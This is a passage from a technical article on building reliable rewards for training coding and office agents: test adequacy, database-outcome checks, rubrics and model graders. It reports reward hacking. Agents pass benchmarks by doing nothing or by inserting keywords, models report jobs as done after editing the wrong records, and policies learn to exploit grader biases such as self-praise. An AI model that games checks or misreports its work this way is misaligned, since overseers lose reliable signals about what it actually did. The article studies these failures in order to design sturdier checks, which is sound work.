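A check that rejects everything also gets a perfect mutation score, so the designer needs to try it on several correct repairs too, such as adding a leap-year rule to the month table or replacing the table with a calendar library. *ExecCritic* (2026) combines both requirements in a reward for training a model to write tests. It runs each generated test on the unrepaired code, the reference solution and up to eight other patches already labelled right or wrong. For a test that qualifies, the reward rises with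 balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right patches it accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects. Rejecting everything gives a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

### Wrong patches that pass

Yu and colleagues measured how often the tests in SWE-bench miss a mistake. They had a language model write extra tests, then ran these on the reference solution and on agents' patches that the original tests had accepted. When a patch and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. They found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (7.7%) and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%). For the affected Lite tasks, the extra tests showed that 170 of the 599 accepted patches were wrong.

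In one task, agents had to make seaborn, a library for drawing charts, fit a curve to pairs of x and y values even when some were missing. The original test removed x and y from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the test but fails when a row lacks only its x value.

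Both percentages are minimums, because the method works only for tasks with at least one accepted patch, about 75% of Lite and 82% of Verified. They are shares of tasks, and the effect on agents' scores was smaller. Correcting both the tests and the way results were read lowered the top agent's score on Verified from 55.0% to 53.6%. The more worrying result for a designer is that these gaps remained after 93 developers had helped vet Verified, so missing tests are evidently hard to notice by reading the existing ones.

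Generated inputs can also leave large gaps in test coverage. KernelBench tested programs on random numbers but never changed the shape of the data or its arrangement in memory. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write tests for such cases, checked those tests by hand and applied them to an existing collection of generated programs. They found that the original check had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

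In some KernelBench tasks, the random inputs barely affected the correct answer. One task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If every input is below 2, the answer is always 0, so a program that ignores its input and returns 0 will pass.

These figures come from older agents and do not show how well current models write code. They are still useful evidence of how different kinds of checks can fail. Handwritten tests can miss combinations of conditions, and a generator can produce thousands of inputs without ever trying an important type.

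### Correct patches that fail

Most SWE-bench tests come from the developers who fixed the original bug. They wrote the tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

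The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests were probably more common in this group than elsewhere, since they are one reason for repeated failure. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the share for the full benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The selection also makes weak tests hard to find, because agents usually pass them. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, started from accepted patches, so they could not count wrongful rejections.

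OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task identified 249 (34.1%).

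Here the percentages refer to the full public set, although tasks that the filter missed got no such review. They also include tasks whose tests are too weak, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set by one person, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

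### Tests that require something nobody asked for

Tests can be too strict. In a problem from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, the tests import a function by the name the original developers gave it, `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't mention that name, so if a correct solution uses a different one, the import fails and the solution is never tested. In a problem from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three faults that the developers fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

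Such tests can reward an agent for remembering a public project. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task description did not explicitly require but the tests did. The model had apparently learned about it from the project's release notes.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looks for faults in individual assertions, the single conditions within a test. An assertion is unsuitable for a reward if passing it requires information that is in neither the task description nor the project's files, such as an exact piece of text, an unspecified function name or an arbitrary design choice. A test for the original wording of a message may be reasonable for the project's own developers, who chose that wording, but it is unfair to an agent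 that has never seen it.

Suppose a hidden test for the date parser expects the error message "day out of range for February". If the project already uses one type of error for all invalid dates, the agent can learn this from the code, so the test can check the error's type instead of its wording. If the exact wording matters because another program reads it, the designer should include the message in the bug report.

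The pylint tests could similarly use a command that existed before the repair, or the instructions could give the required function name. For sympy, the designer could describe all three faults or remove the tests for two of them. If a task can't be fixed in these ways, the designer should leave it out of training. After loosening any test, the designer should run the broken versions again, because one of them may pass the new test.

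### Running tests or asking a model

A designer can ask a model whether a patch works instead of running tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods as rewards for training the same coding agent. The judge reads the full transcript and the patch, then answers yes or no to whether the agent solved the problem. The relative probability of "yes" gives a score between 0 and 1.

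One version of the reward combined test results with the judge's score. An attempt earned 1 plus the judge's score if it passed the tests, and only the judge's score if it finished but failed them. An unfinished attempt earned the judge's score minus 0.5. Attempts with the same test result could therefore earn different rewards, but an attempt that failed the tests could never earn more than one that passed.

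On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with tests alone solved 51.8% of the problems, and the agent trained with the combination solved 54.8%. With the judge alone, the agent improved faster at first but gained less later on. The researchers also tested the agents on four other benchmarks, with these percentages solved:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
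|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A judge is well calibrated if its scores match the actual success rate. For example, about 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 should be correct. The poorly calibrated judge was trained on about 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for the main judge.

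Choosing a judge by how well it picks the best patch from a group can be misleading. In an earlier experiment by Shum and colleagues, two judges used this way raised an agent's success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the judges were used as rewards, one produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The judge that led to the collapse often gave high scores to wrong patches and low scores to correct ones. A designer should therefore measure how well a judge separates right from wrong across all kinds of attempts.

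The study doesn't show that a judge can work without tests. The main judge was trained on patches labelled by tests, so it may have learned some of the tests' mistakes. The final scores also came from tests, so the comparison can't show whether the judge caught wrong patches that the tests accepted. The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 problems, on a benchmark with the flaws described above.

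A model can also help find mistakes, which running the code then confirms. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* counts an accepted patch as wrong only if two language models label it incorrect and running a counterexample, an input on which the patch fails, confirms this. The rule misses some incomplete fixes that have no runnable counterexample. But for the date parser, a model could flag the missing century rule and generate "29 Feb 2100" as a test input. If the patched parser accepts that date, the patch is wrong, and the designer can add the new test to the check.

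## Checking outcomes in administrative tasks

An administrative task usually ends with changes to records, such as a ledger entry, a new booking date or a closed support ticket. A program can check the result by comparing the database before and after the episode. This can catch errors that the agent's own report leaves out. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested many models on business tasks. In some failures, the agent updated the wrong record, sometimes while reporting that it had finished the job.

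### Three conditions on the records

A check of this kind can combine three yes/no conditions:

$$R = N \times U \times O$$

Here $N=1$ if every needed change is present, $U=1$ if every protected record is unchanged, and $O=1$ if the required look-ups and approvals came before the changes that depend on them. Each is otherwise 0, so the agent earns a reward of 1 only if all three conditions hold. Li and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing structure in Thinkingbox, their environment for business tasks, where an attempt must pass every check for its task.

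For the €412 expense claim, the rule for needed changes could require the new ledger entries for this employee and trip to add up to €362. Such a rule has to be hard to satisfy by accident or by producing only a superficial sign of success. Zhu and colleagues found a check that was too easy to satisfy in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. One attack makes a database pause, and the check searched the database log for the command "SLEEP". An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused, which inflated the measured performance by 32.5%. A check that searched the ledger for the text "362" would have a similar weakness, because the agent could put the number in a comment.

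Protecting every record and then listing the exceptions is safest, because nobody can predict every mistaken edit. The exceptions include the changes the task requires and details the software fills in, such as timestamps and entry numbers.

The final records can't establish the order of events. If a payment needs a manager's approval, the database may look the same whether the approval came before or after the payment, so the check also needs a log of the agent's tool calls. Copies of the records taken after each call can reveal temporary changes. For example, an agent might enter €412 and then correct it to €362. This does no harm if the first entry was a draft, but if it released a bank transfer, the company has already overpaid.

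The order condition should cover only steps that the task requires, because an agent may have a good reason to work in an unusual order. It should also accept different ways of doing the same thing. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, trained a tutoring agent that manages course files and student records. Their check gives credit for reading a file in several pieces but not for reading only its header.

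### Five episodes of the expense check

For the expense claim, the check compares these records:

| Record | Before | After a correct episode | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim status | Pending | Partly approved | Must change |
| Ledger entries for this employee and trip | None | €362 in total | Must change |
| A colleague's client dinner in the ledger | €82 | €82 | Must stay the same |
| Hotel limit in the expense policy | €140 a night | €140 a night | Must stay the same |
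| Messages to the employee about the claim | None | One message | Must change |

The order rule is that the agent must see the relevant policy and the receipts before it writes to the ledger.

The table compares the three-condition check with two simpler ones on five episodes. The first four episodes concern this claim, and the fifth concerns a separate claim for a €30 taxi fare without a receipt, which the agent should refuse in full. In every episode, the agent reads the policy and receipts first and sends the employee a message with the right decision. One of the simpler checks looks only at the message. The other requires the ledger to match a reference copy exactly, with a single new line of €362 for the first claim and no new line for the taxi fare.

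| Episode | Message only | Exact match | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters €362 on one line | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The agent enters €280 for lodging and €82 for meals | Accepts | **Wrongly rejects** | Accepts |
| The agent makes no ledger entry | **Wrongly accepts** | Rejects | Rejects: a needed change is missing |
| The agent enters €362 but deletes the colleague's €82 dinner as a duplicate | **Wrongly accepts** | Rejects | Rejects: a protected record changed |
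| The agent refuses the taxi claim and records the reason | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The exact match makes only one mistake here, and it can work well if the designer chooses tasks with one correct final state. Li and colleagues do this by leaving out any task with several defensible results. A designer who wants to keep such tasks has to accept every state that a successful agent could reach, as Zhu and colleagues advise. For the ledger, a rule about the total and the permitted categories is easier to write than a list of every acceptable combination of entries.

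### When the message needs its own condition

Sending a message creates a record, so the program can confirm that the agent sent one to the right person, but not that the message is correct. Li and colleagues add a condition on the final reply only when the task includes something essential that the database can't show, which is the case for 30 of their 507 tasks. In some of these, the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification, and in others it must tell the customer about a policy limit.

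In the other 477 tasks, an agent can update the records correctly, tell the customer something false and still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which they accepted to keep a model grader's inconsistency out of most verdicts.

The intended outcome of the expense claim includes telling the employee the amount and the reasons for refusing €50, so the check needs a fourth condition:

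$$R = N \times U \times O \times M$$

where $M=1$ if the message is right. A program could look for "€362", but a message listing every possible amount would pass that test. A ban on "€412" would reject the accurate sentence "We can pay €362 of the €412 you claimed." Judging whether the explanation is right usually requires a model grader.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

The exact match has a weakness that the table doesn't show. On the taxi claim, an agent that does nothing also leaves the ledger unchanged, so it passes.

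Zhu and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark that tests customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a company policy and uses tools to read and change a database. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for particular text.

Some requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, are deliberately impossible. They make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The agent should recognise the problem and decline, but the benchmark counts the task as a success if the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent returning empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks without looking up a ticket or reading the rules. This is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

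The text matching had a related flaw. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the expected answer was text copied from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a model grader also accepted empty replies for tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

In training, such a check would reward an agent for doing nothing on more than a third of the airline tasks. This would be especially damaging early on, when the agent seldom completes the tasks that require a change, because doing nothing could be its most reliable source of reward.

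The check for a refusal should therefore look for evidence that the agent did the work. For the taxi claim, it could require the agent to look for the receipt, set the status to "refused", choose "missing receipt" as the reason and write to the employee. An agent could learn to perform these steps for every claim, so the designer should also include nearly identical claims that the company must pay, such as the same taxi fare with a receipt attached. An agent that always refuses then fails one claim in each pair. Wang and colleagues do something similar for clarifying questions. Some of their training requests lack necessary information, while others are complete, and the agent loses reward for asking unnecessary questions about the complete ones.

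### Changes caused by hidden rules

Business software often changes records by itself. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a test version of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and technical faults. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are sequences of steps that start automatically when certain conditions hold.

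In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. If the employee now has more than three items, one workflow lowers their security clearance. This triggers a second workflow, which removes any item that needs a higher clearance. The agent sees only a message that its assignment succeeded, although the employee may have lost equipment as a result. Such chains can be long. For one operation on a fault report, the environment logged 88 changes, including 78 new entries.

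Gupta and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on 50 tasks that took 13 steps on average. When the agents saw only the normal tool responses, they reached the stated goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but reached it without breaking a constraint in only 2% to 8%. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reached the goal in 19 tasks but broke a constraint in 16 of them, so checking only the goal would have meant accepting all 19.

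The researchers then showed the agents a log of every database change, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose to between 14% and 30%. The study didn't train any agents, so it didn't measure how well they could learn these rules from repeated attempts.

Automatic changes can also make a check reject correct work. Suppose the finance software keeps a running total of each department's travel costs, and the total rises from €1,940 to €2,302 when the agent enters €362. A rule that no other record may change would reject this episode. A better check calculates the expected total and compares it with the one in the database. Exempting the total from the rule would let an agent edit it directly without penalty.

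Wang and colleagues use this approach for their tutoring agent. When the agent records a learning event, the software automatically updates parts of the student's profile. The check applies the same update rules to its own copy of the records, then compares that copy with the real profile. It can therefore distinguish changes that follow from a valid event from direct edits by the agent.

The program must also wait for delayed workflows to finish before it takes the final copy. If a hidden rule determines whether the agent succeeds, the designer needs to make sure the agent can discover it from the documentation or the affected records.

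### Training a tutor to leave records alone

Wang and colleagues show how much the quality of an agent's answers can differ from the accuracy of the records it keeps. Their agent helps students with mathematics, programming, science and study plans. It has 16 tools for reading and writing files, recording student progress, searching past sessions and managing reminders.

In one task, a student asks for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout for self-testing. Before training, the agent wrote an accurate handout but also recorded a learning event. The software then updated the student's knowledge profile, although the student had not submitted any work. A later session could therefore build on progress the student had not made.

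The researchers tested the untrained model, Qwen3.8-27B, three times on each of 60 tasks. Of the 180 episodes, 169 passed a model grader's assessment of the content, but only 92 of those also passed the checks on records and procedure. A reward based on content alone would have accepted the other 77 despite their faults. Across all 180 episodes, 63 failed a check for a required state, 84 had side effects, and some had both problems.

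The reward for training was

$$R = (1-C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J).$$

$T$ is the share of required effects the agent achieved, and $P$ is the share of rules about order and procedure it followed. $J$ is a model grader's score for the content, based on the saved files and records as well as the conversation. $C$ is 1 if the agent made a critical error, such as changing a protected file, recording the same attempt twice or raising a student's mastery score without evidence.

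Suppose an agent achieves every required effect, follows half of the procedural rules and gets 0.9 for content. Its reward is $0.35 + 0.175 + 0.27 = 0.795$. If it also changes a protected file, the reward is 0. This formula penalizes missing work and broken procedural rules less than the three-condition product does, but both give 0 when a protected record is changed. Wang and colleagues argue that an incomplete study plan can still provide a useful learning signal, while a corrupted record does harm however well the agent explains the lesson.

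They trained the model on 1,000 tasks for 250 updates of 32 episodes each. They then tested it on the same 60 tasks as before, which people had written separately from the training set. Fully successful episodes rose from 92 to 145. Required-state failures fell from 63 to 1, and side-effect failures fell from 84 to 18. The share of judged episodes with acceptable content stayed at 93.9%, so almost all of the improvement came from how the agent handled records and procedure.

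The results varied greatly by type of task:

| Type of task | Successful episodes before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a topic | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reusing existing exercises | 3 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Asking for details and planning | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Diagnosing a student's mistake | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Updating preferences in a profile | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Changing reminders | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

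The agent improved most where it had to avoid unnecessary changes or ask a question before saving a plan. It did not improve on diagnosis, which often requires reading the student's history and then updating certain fields. In one case, the trained agent explained a programming mistake correctly but edited the profile without reading the earlier records. Wang and colleagues suggest that with a single reward for the whole episode, this sequence is harder to learn than writing less. The small declines in the last two rows would fit that explanation, but each row covers only two tasks.

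The researchers didn't train comparison models with parts of the reward removed, so the study can't show how much the penalty for critical errors contributed and how much the checks on procedure did. Because the test used the same types of task and record checks as the training, any mistaken rule in the checks could have raised both the training and test scores.

### Learning from 24 scenarios

A record check takes a lot of work to prepare, but a small number of tasks may be enough to train an agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps, such as email, payment and shopping apps. Each task has tests that check whether the agent made the requested changes, avoided unwanted ones and, where relevant, gave the correct final answer.

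The training method, LOOP, compares attempts at the same task in groups of six. Each attempt's reward was the share of tests it passed, so an agent that made an unwanted change could still receive part of the reward. The training set contained 24 scenarios with three versions each, or 72 tasks.

The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 39.2% to 71.3% on 168 new tasks. On 417 harder tasks, some with apps it had not used in training, it improved from 21.0% to 45.7%. A task counts as successful only if the agent completes it fully. Imitation training on AppWorld's own solutions reached only 6.2% on the first set. A more traditional form of reinforcement learning with a second network reached 50.8%, so the training method mattered as well as the check.

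The trained agent kept finding different ways to complete the same task. In one test, Chen and colleagues ran it 100 times on a request to "like" payments involving the user's roommates. It succeeded 98 times, and 94 of the successful attempts used a unique sequence of calls. A check that required one particular sequence would have rejected at least 94 correct attempts.

Training also made the agent more careful, although the reward didn't directly depend on this. The agent consulted the apps' documentation about 60% more often and used words such as "assuming" about 30 times less often in its reasoning. Before training, it had treated the user's contacts in a payment app as roommates and sent reminders to the wrong people. Afterwards, it looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. An agent may therefore learn useful look-ups from the final result alone, which is a reason to keep the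 order condition short. But AppWorld has no impossible requests or steps where the user must confirm an action, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would also learn to refuse or ask for approval from the final result alone.

### Scoring the calls instead of the records

In the Jira and Confluence training by Vissa and colleagues, a program calculated the reward from the list of tool calls and their contents, which took less work than comparing the final records. The program gave points for correct values, such as a page's title and location, and for reading a record before changing it. It deducted points for errors such as duplicate pages and invented tool names.

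The average reward rose in four of the five kinds of task:

| Task | Reward before training | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create both a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The fifth task, moving a ticket to a new status, used the reward of 0.25 per call described earlier. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model already scored 1.00 on it. Such a reward is saturated, meaning that attempts reach the maximum regardless of quality, so it provides no signal for training. Vissa and colleagues reported this and excluded the task from their main claim.

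Mistakes could also go unpenalized in the combined task. Its possible points add up to 1.35, but the program caps the reward at 1. An agent that earned every bonus could apparently get three of the nine expected values wrong, worth 0.10 each, and still receive the maximum if its calls remained valid.

Scoring calls is fast and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't check what the software did with them. In a system like the one Gupta and colleagues studied, a correct call can start a chain of harmful changes. The evidence that the agent learned is also limited, because each kind of task had only 6 to 12 prompts and the researchers did not test the agent on new ones.

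### Separate databases and repeated success

Each attempt needs its own copy of the starting records. Suppose the first of 16 attempts at the expense claim enters €362, and the second begins with that entry still in the ledger. A check of the final total may then pass the second attempt if the agent does nothing, but will fail it if the agent enters the claim correctly, because the total will be €724.

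Thinkingbox gives every attempt an isolated session and resets its database. Li and colleagues stress that attempts must not share stored tool results either, since an agent could otherwise receive information from another attempt. They also fix the date for each task, because a refund or an insurance extension may be valid only for a certain period.

Live websites make this kind of control impossible. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked properly because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

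Li and colleagues also used Thinkingbox's outcome rewards for training. Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate on single attempts at the benchmark's tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The largest gain was in technical support for bank employees, from 47.9% to 62.4%. These averages can conceal large differences in reliability.

To measure reliability, the researchers ran each model 20 times on every task. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi K3 on 57.4%, a gap of 9 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times and Kimi K3 completed 17.6%, a gap of 30 points.

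If a model succeeds occasionally, training can reinforce those successful attempts. A company that uses the agent needs more reliability, since it can't process the same claim 20 times on its live ledger and keep the best result. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success on each claim has only about a 12% chance of handling 20 independent claims without a mistake.

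## Grading outcomes that code cannot decide

A report, a spreadsheet with commentary and a reply to a customer's complaint all have qualities that code cannot fully check, as does the message to the employee in the expense claim. A designer can make the grading more reliable by splitting the requirement into small yes/no items, using code to check every item it can decide, and leaving the rest to a model grader.

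For the expense message, "Is this a good reply?" could be split into four questions: whether the message says the company will pay €362, whether it gives the hotel limit as the reason for refusing €20, whether it gives the missing receipt as the reason for refusing €30, and whether it avoids promising anything else. A model grader can answer each one if it also has the policy and the ledger entries.

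### Writing items that a grader can judge

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes using this procedure on a large scale. Xiaomi built thousands of simulated office environments, with tasks graded by yes/no items. Code checks properties such as database values and file formats, and a model grader judges more open-ended content. To find ambiguous items, the developers put the same question to one model several times and to several different models. If the verdicts differ, the item probably needs rewriting.

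Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. Xiaomi therefore collected attempts by weaker and stronger models and had a review agent compare the attempts with the rubric's verdicts. The agent loosened rubric items that rejected valid work and tightened those that accepted incomplete work. The developers also tested the rubric on wrong solutions that looked correct.

The wording of an item affects how often a grader gets it wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort 53,447 cases in which a grader had credited an item that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of them, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. An item such as "explains both refusals" is prone to the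 most common mistake, so the expense rubric has a separate item for each refusal.

### A rubric for a supplier-spending summary

In an invented example, an agent must read a quarter's invoices and prepare a spreadsheet with a page of commentary for the finance director. The true total is €1,240,000. The weights are also invented.

| Item | Decided by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The file opens and has the requested sheets | Code | 1 |
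| The total matches the ledger | Code | 2 |
| The five largest suppliers and their amounts match the ledger | Code | 1 |
| The agent changed nothing in the ledger | Code | 1 |
| A labelled cell names the supplier whose costs rose most | Code | 1 |
| The commentary gives a reason for that rise that the purchase records support | Model | 2 |
| The commentary warns that a large contract ends next quarter | Model | 1 |
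| Every statement about a supplier has support in the records | Model | 1 |

The agent has to name the supplier in the labelled cell so that code can check the answer. If the agent could name the supplier anywhere in the commentary, a model would have to find and interpret the relevant sentence.

The most common way to combine such items is a weighted sum. If $c_i$ is 1 when item $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight, the score is

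$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose one report omits a batch of small invoices and gives the total as €1,192,000, but satisfies the other seven items, so it scores 8/10. Another has the right total, but its commentary neither explains the rise nor mentions the contract, so it scores 7/10. The weighted sum therefore gives a higher score to the report that misleads the director about how much the company spent.

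Raising the weight of the total from 2 to 4 would rank the reports correctly, with 0.67 for the one with the false total and 0.75 for the one with thin commentary. But the report with the false total would still earn most of the reward. If the average score in its group were 0.5, training would make the behaviour that produced that report more likely.

The better correction is to make the item mandatory. Let $T=1$ if the total is right and $U=1$ if the ledger is unchanged, and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

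$$R = T \times U \times S.$$

| Rule | False total | Thin commentary | No faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Full reward from 0.70 upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All eight items must hold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, with the total and the unchanged ledger mandatory | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Requiring all eight items also excludes the false total, but the grader's mistakes then add up, as random test failures do. If a model grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied item, requiring the three model-graded items would reject 14% of faultless reports, and having the model grade all eight would raise that to 34%. Mandatory items should therefore be few and, where possible, decided by code.

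For some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* combines tests and rubrics in a similar way. The reward is the test result, 0 or 1, multiplied by two scores from a grader, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the agent worked. An attempt that passes the tests with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and any attempt that fails them gets 0. The grader can inspect the code and the execution results in the agent's own environment.

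### Full reward from 0.70 upwards

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained one model on coding, terminal and office tasks together. The office tasks involve email, calendars and documents, and programs, the state of the environment and a model grader all contribute to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The basic reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge 0.70 \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

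This rule lets the agent learn even when no attempt in a group succeeds, since an attempt that scores 0.5 still earns more reward than one that scores 0.2. It also removes any incentive to satisfy the last few items, which is useful if the grader judges those least reliably.

However, the threshold hides which items failed. In the spending example, it gives both flawed reports the same reward as the faultless one, so training does not push the agent to correct the total. It also magnifies small grading errors near the threshold. If the grader wrongly credits an item worth 0.05, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.70 and the reward jumps from 0.65 to 1. A designer can keep the benefits of a threshold by applying it only to the optional items.

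Zhang and colleagues also count a score of at least 0.70 as success when they evaluate the trained model. On 150 office tasks, the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 12.0% to 71.3%. That is a large improvement, but an agent can succeed by this measure without doing everything the task requires.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B graded the training attempts and Kimi-K2.6 graded the evaluation, so the improvement can't come only from quirks of the Qwen grader that Kimi doesn't share. On a separate benchmark, Claw-Eval, with a third grader and a threshold of 0.75, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 60.2% to 73.3%. Changing the grader doesn't protect against faults in the rubric or grading mistakes that most models make.

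### Rubrics compared with a single overall score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rubric is worth writing when a designer could ask a model to rate each result from 1 to 10. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench questions, using criteria written by physicians.

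| What the grader had when it rated an answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The best rubric outperformed the bare rating by 12 points and the rating with a reference answer by about 4, so a designer who already has good reference answers can expect a smaller gain from rubrics. In a related experiment, one generic list of criteria for every question worked less well than criteria written for each question.

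GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is less exposed to this problem. The rubric's relative advantage over the bare rating was at most 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. These results cover only single answers, and Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with tools need separate testing.

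In these experiments, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This did better overall than a fixed weighted sum, which the researchers call brittle but easier to interpret. Exact weights seem to matter little. Removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, whereas keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. But for the spending summary, an overall rating would bring back the original problem, because the designer couldn't see how much the total had counted toward the rating.

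### Errors that grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how a grader's errors change as training continues. Their reference was a panel of three leading models from different companies. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 for agreement with medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure that counts "met" and "not met" equally and has a maximum of 100. This is within the range other studies report for agreement between human graders, so the panel is a good reference but can be wrong.

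They then compared cheaper graders with the panel's majority vote on answers from an untrained model.

| Grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Undeserved credit, medical | Undeserved credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The rest of the disagreements were wrongful refusals, which were less common for every grader. Even an undeserved-credit rate of 10% can matter, because training steers the model toward answers that receive such credit. When the researchers trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as grader, they looked at the items that the grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The whole panel rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B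 as grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The damage also appeared on HealthBench. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures could vary. The weaker grader is the one Gunjal and colleagues used.

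Checking a grader's accuracy before training is not enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model against several graders of maths answers and found that a grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether training would exploit its errors.

Other studies have reported that graders favour long answers, a flattering tone and self-praise. To measure the harm from such preferences, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added them to a grader one at a time. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the unaltered grader. When the grader gave a bonus for self-praise, the trained model scored only 36.1, below its score before training. It scored 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for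 a warm tone. The model learned to exploit the added preference in six of eight settings. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment shows how harmful a preference can be but doesn't measure how strong such preferences usually are.

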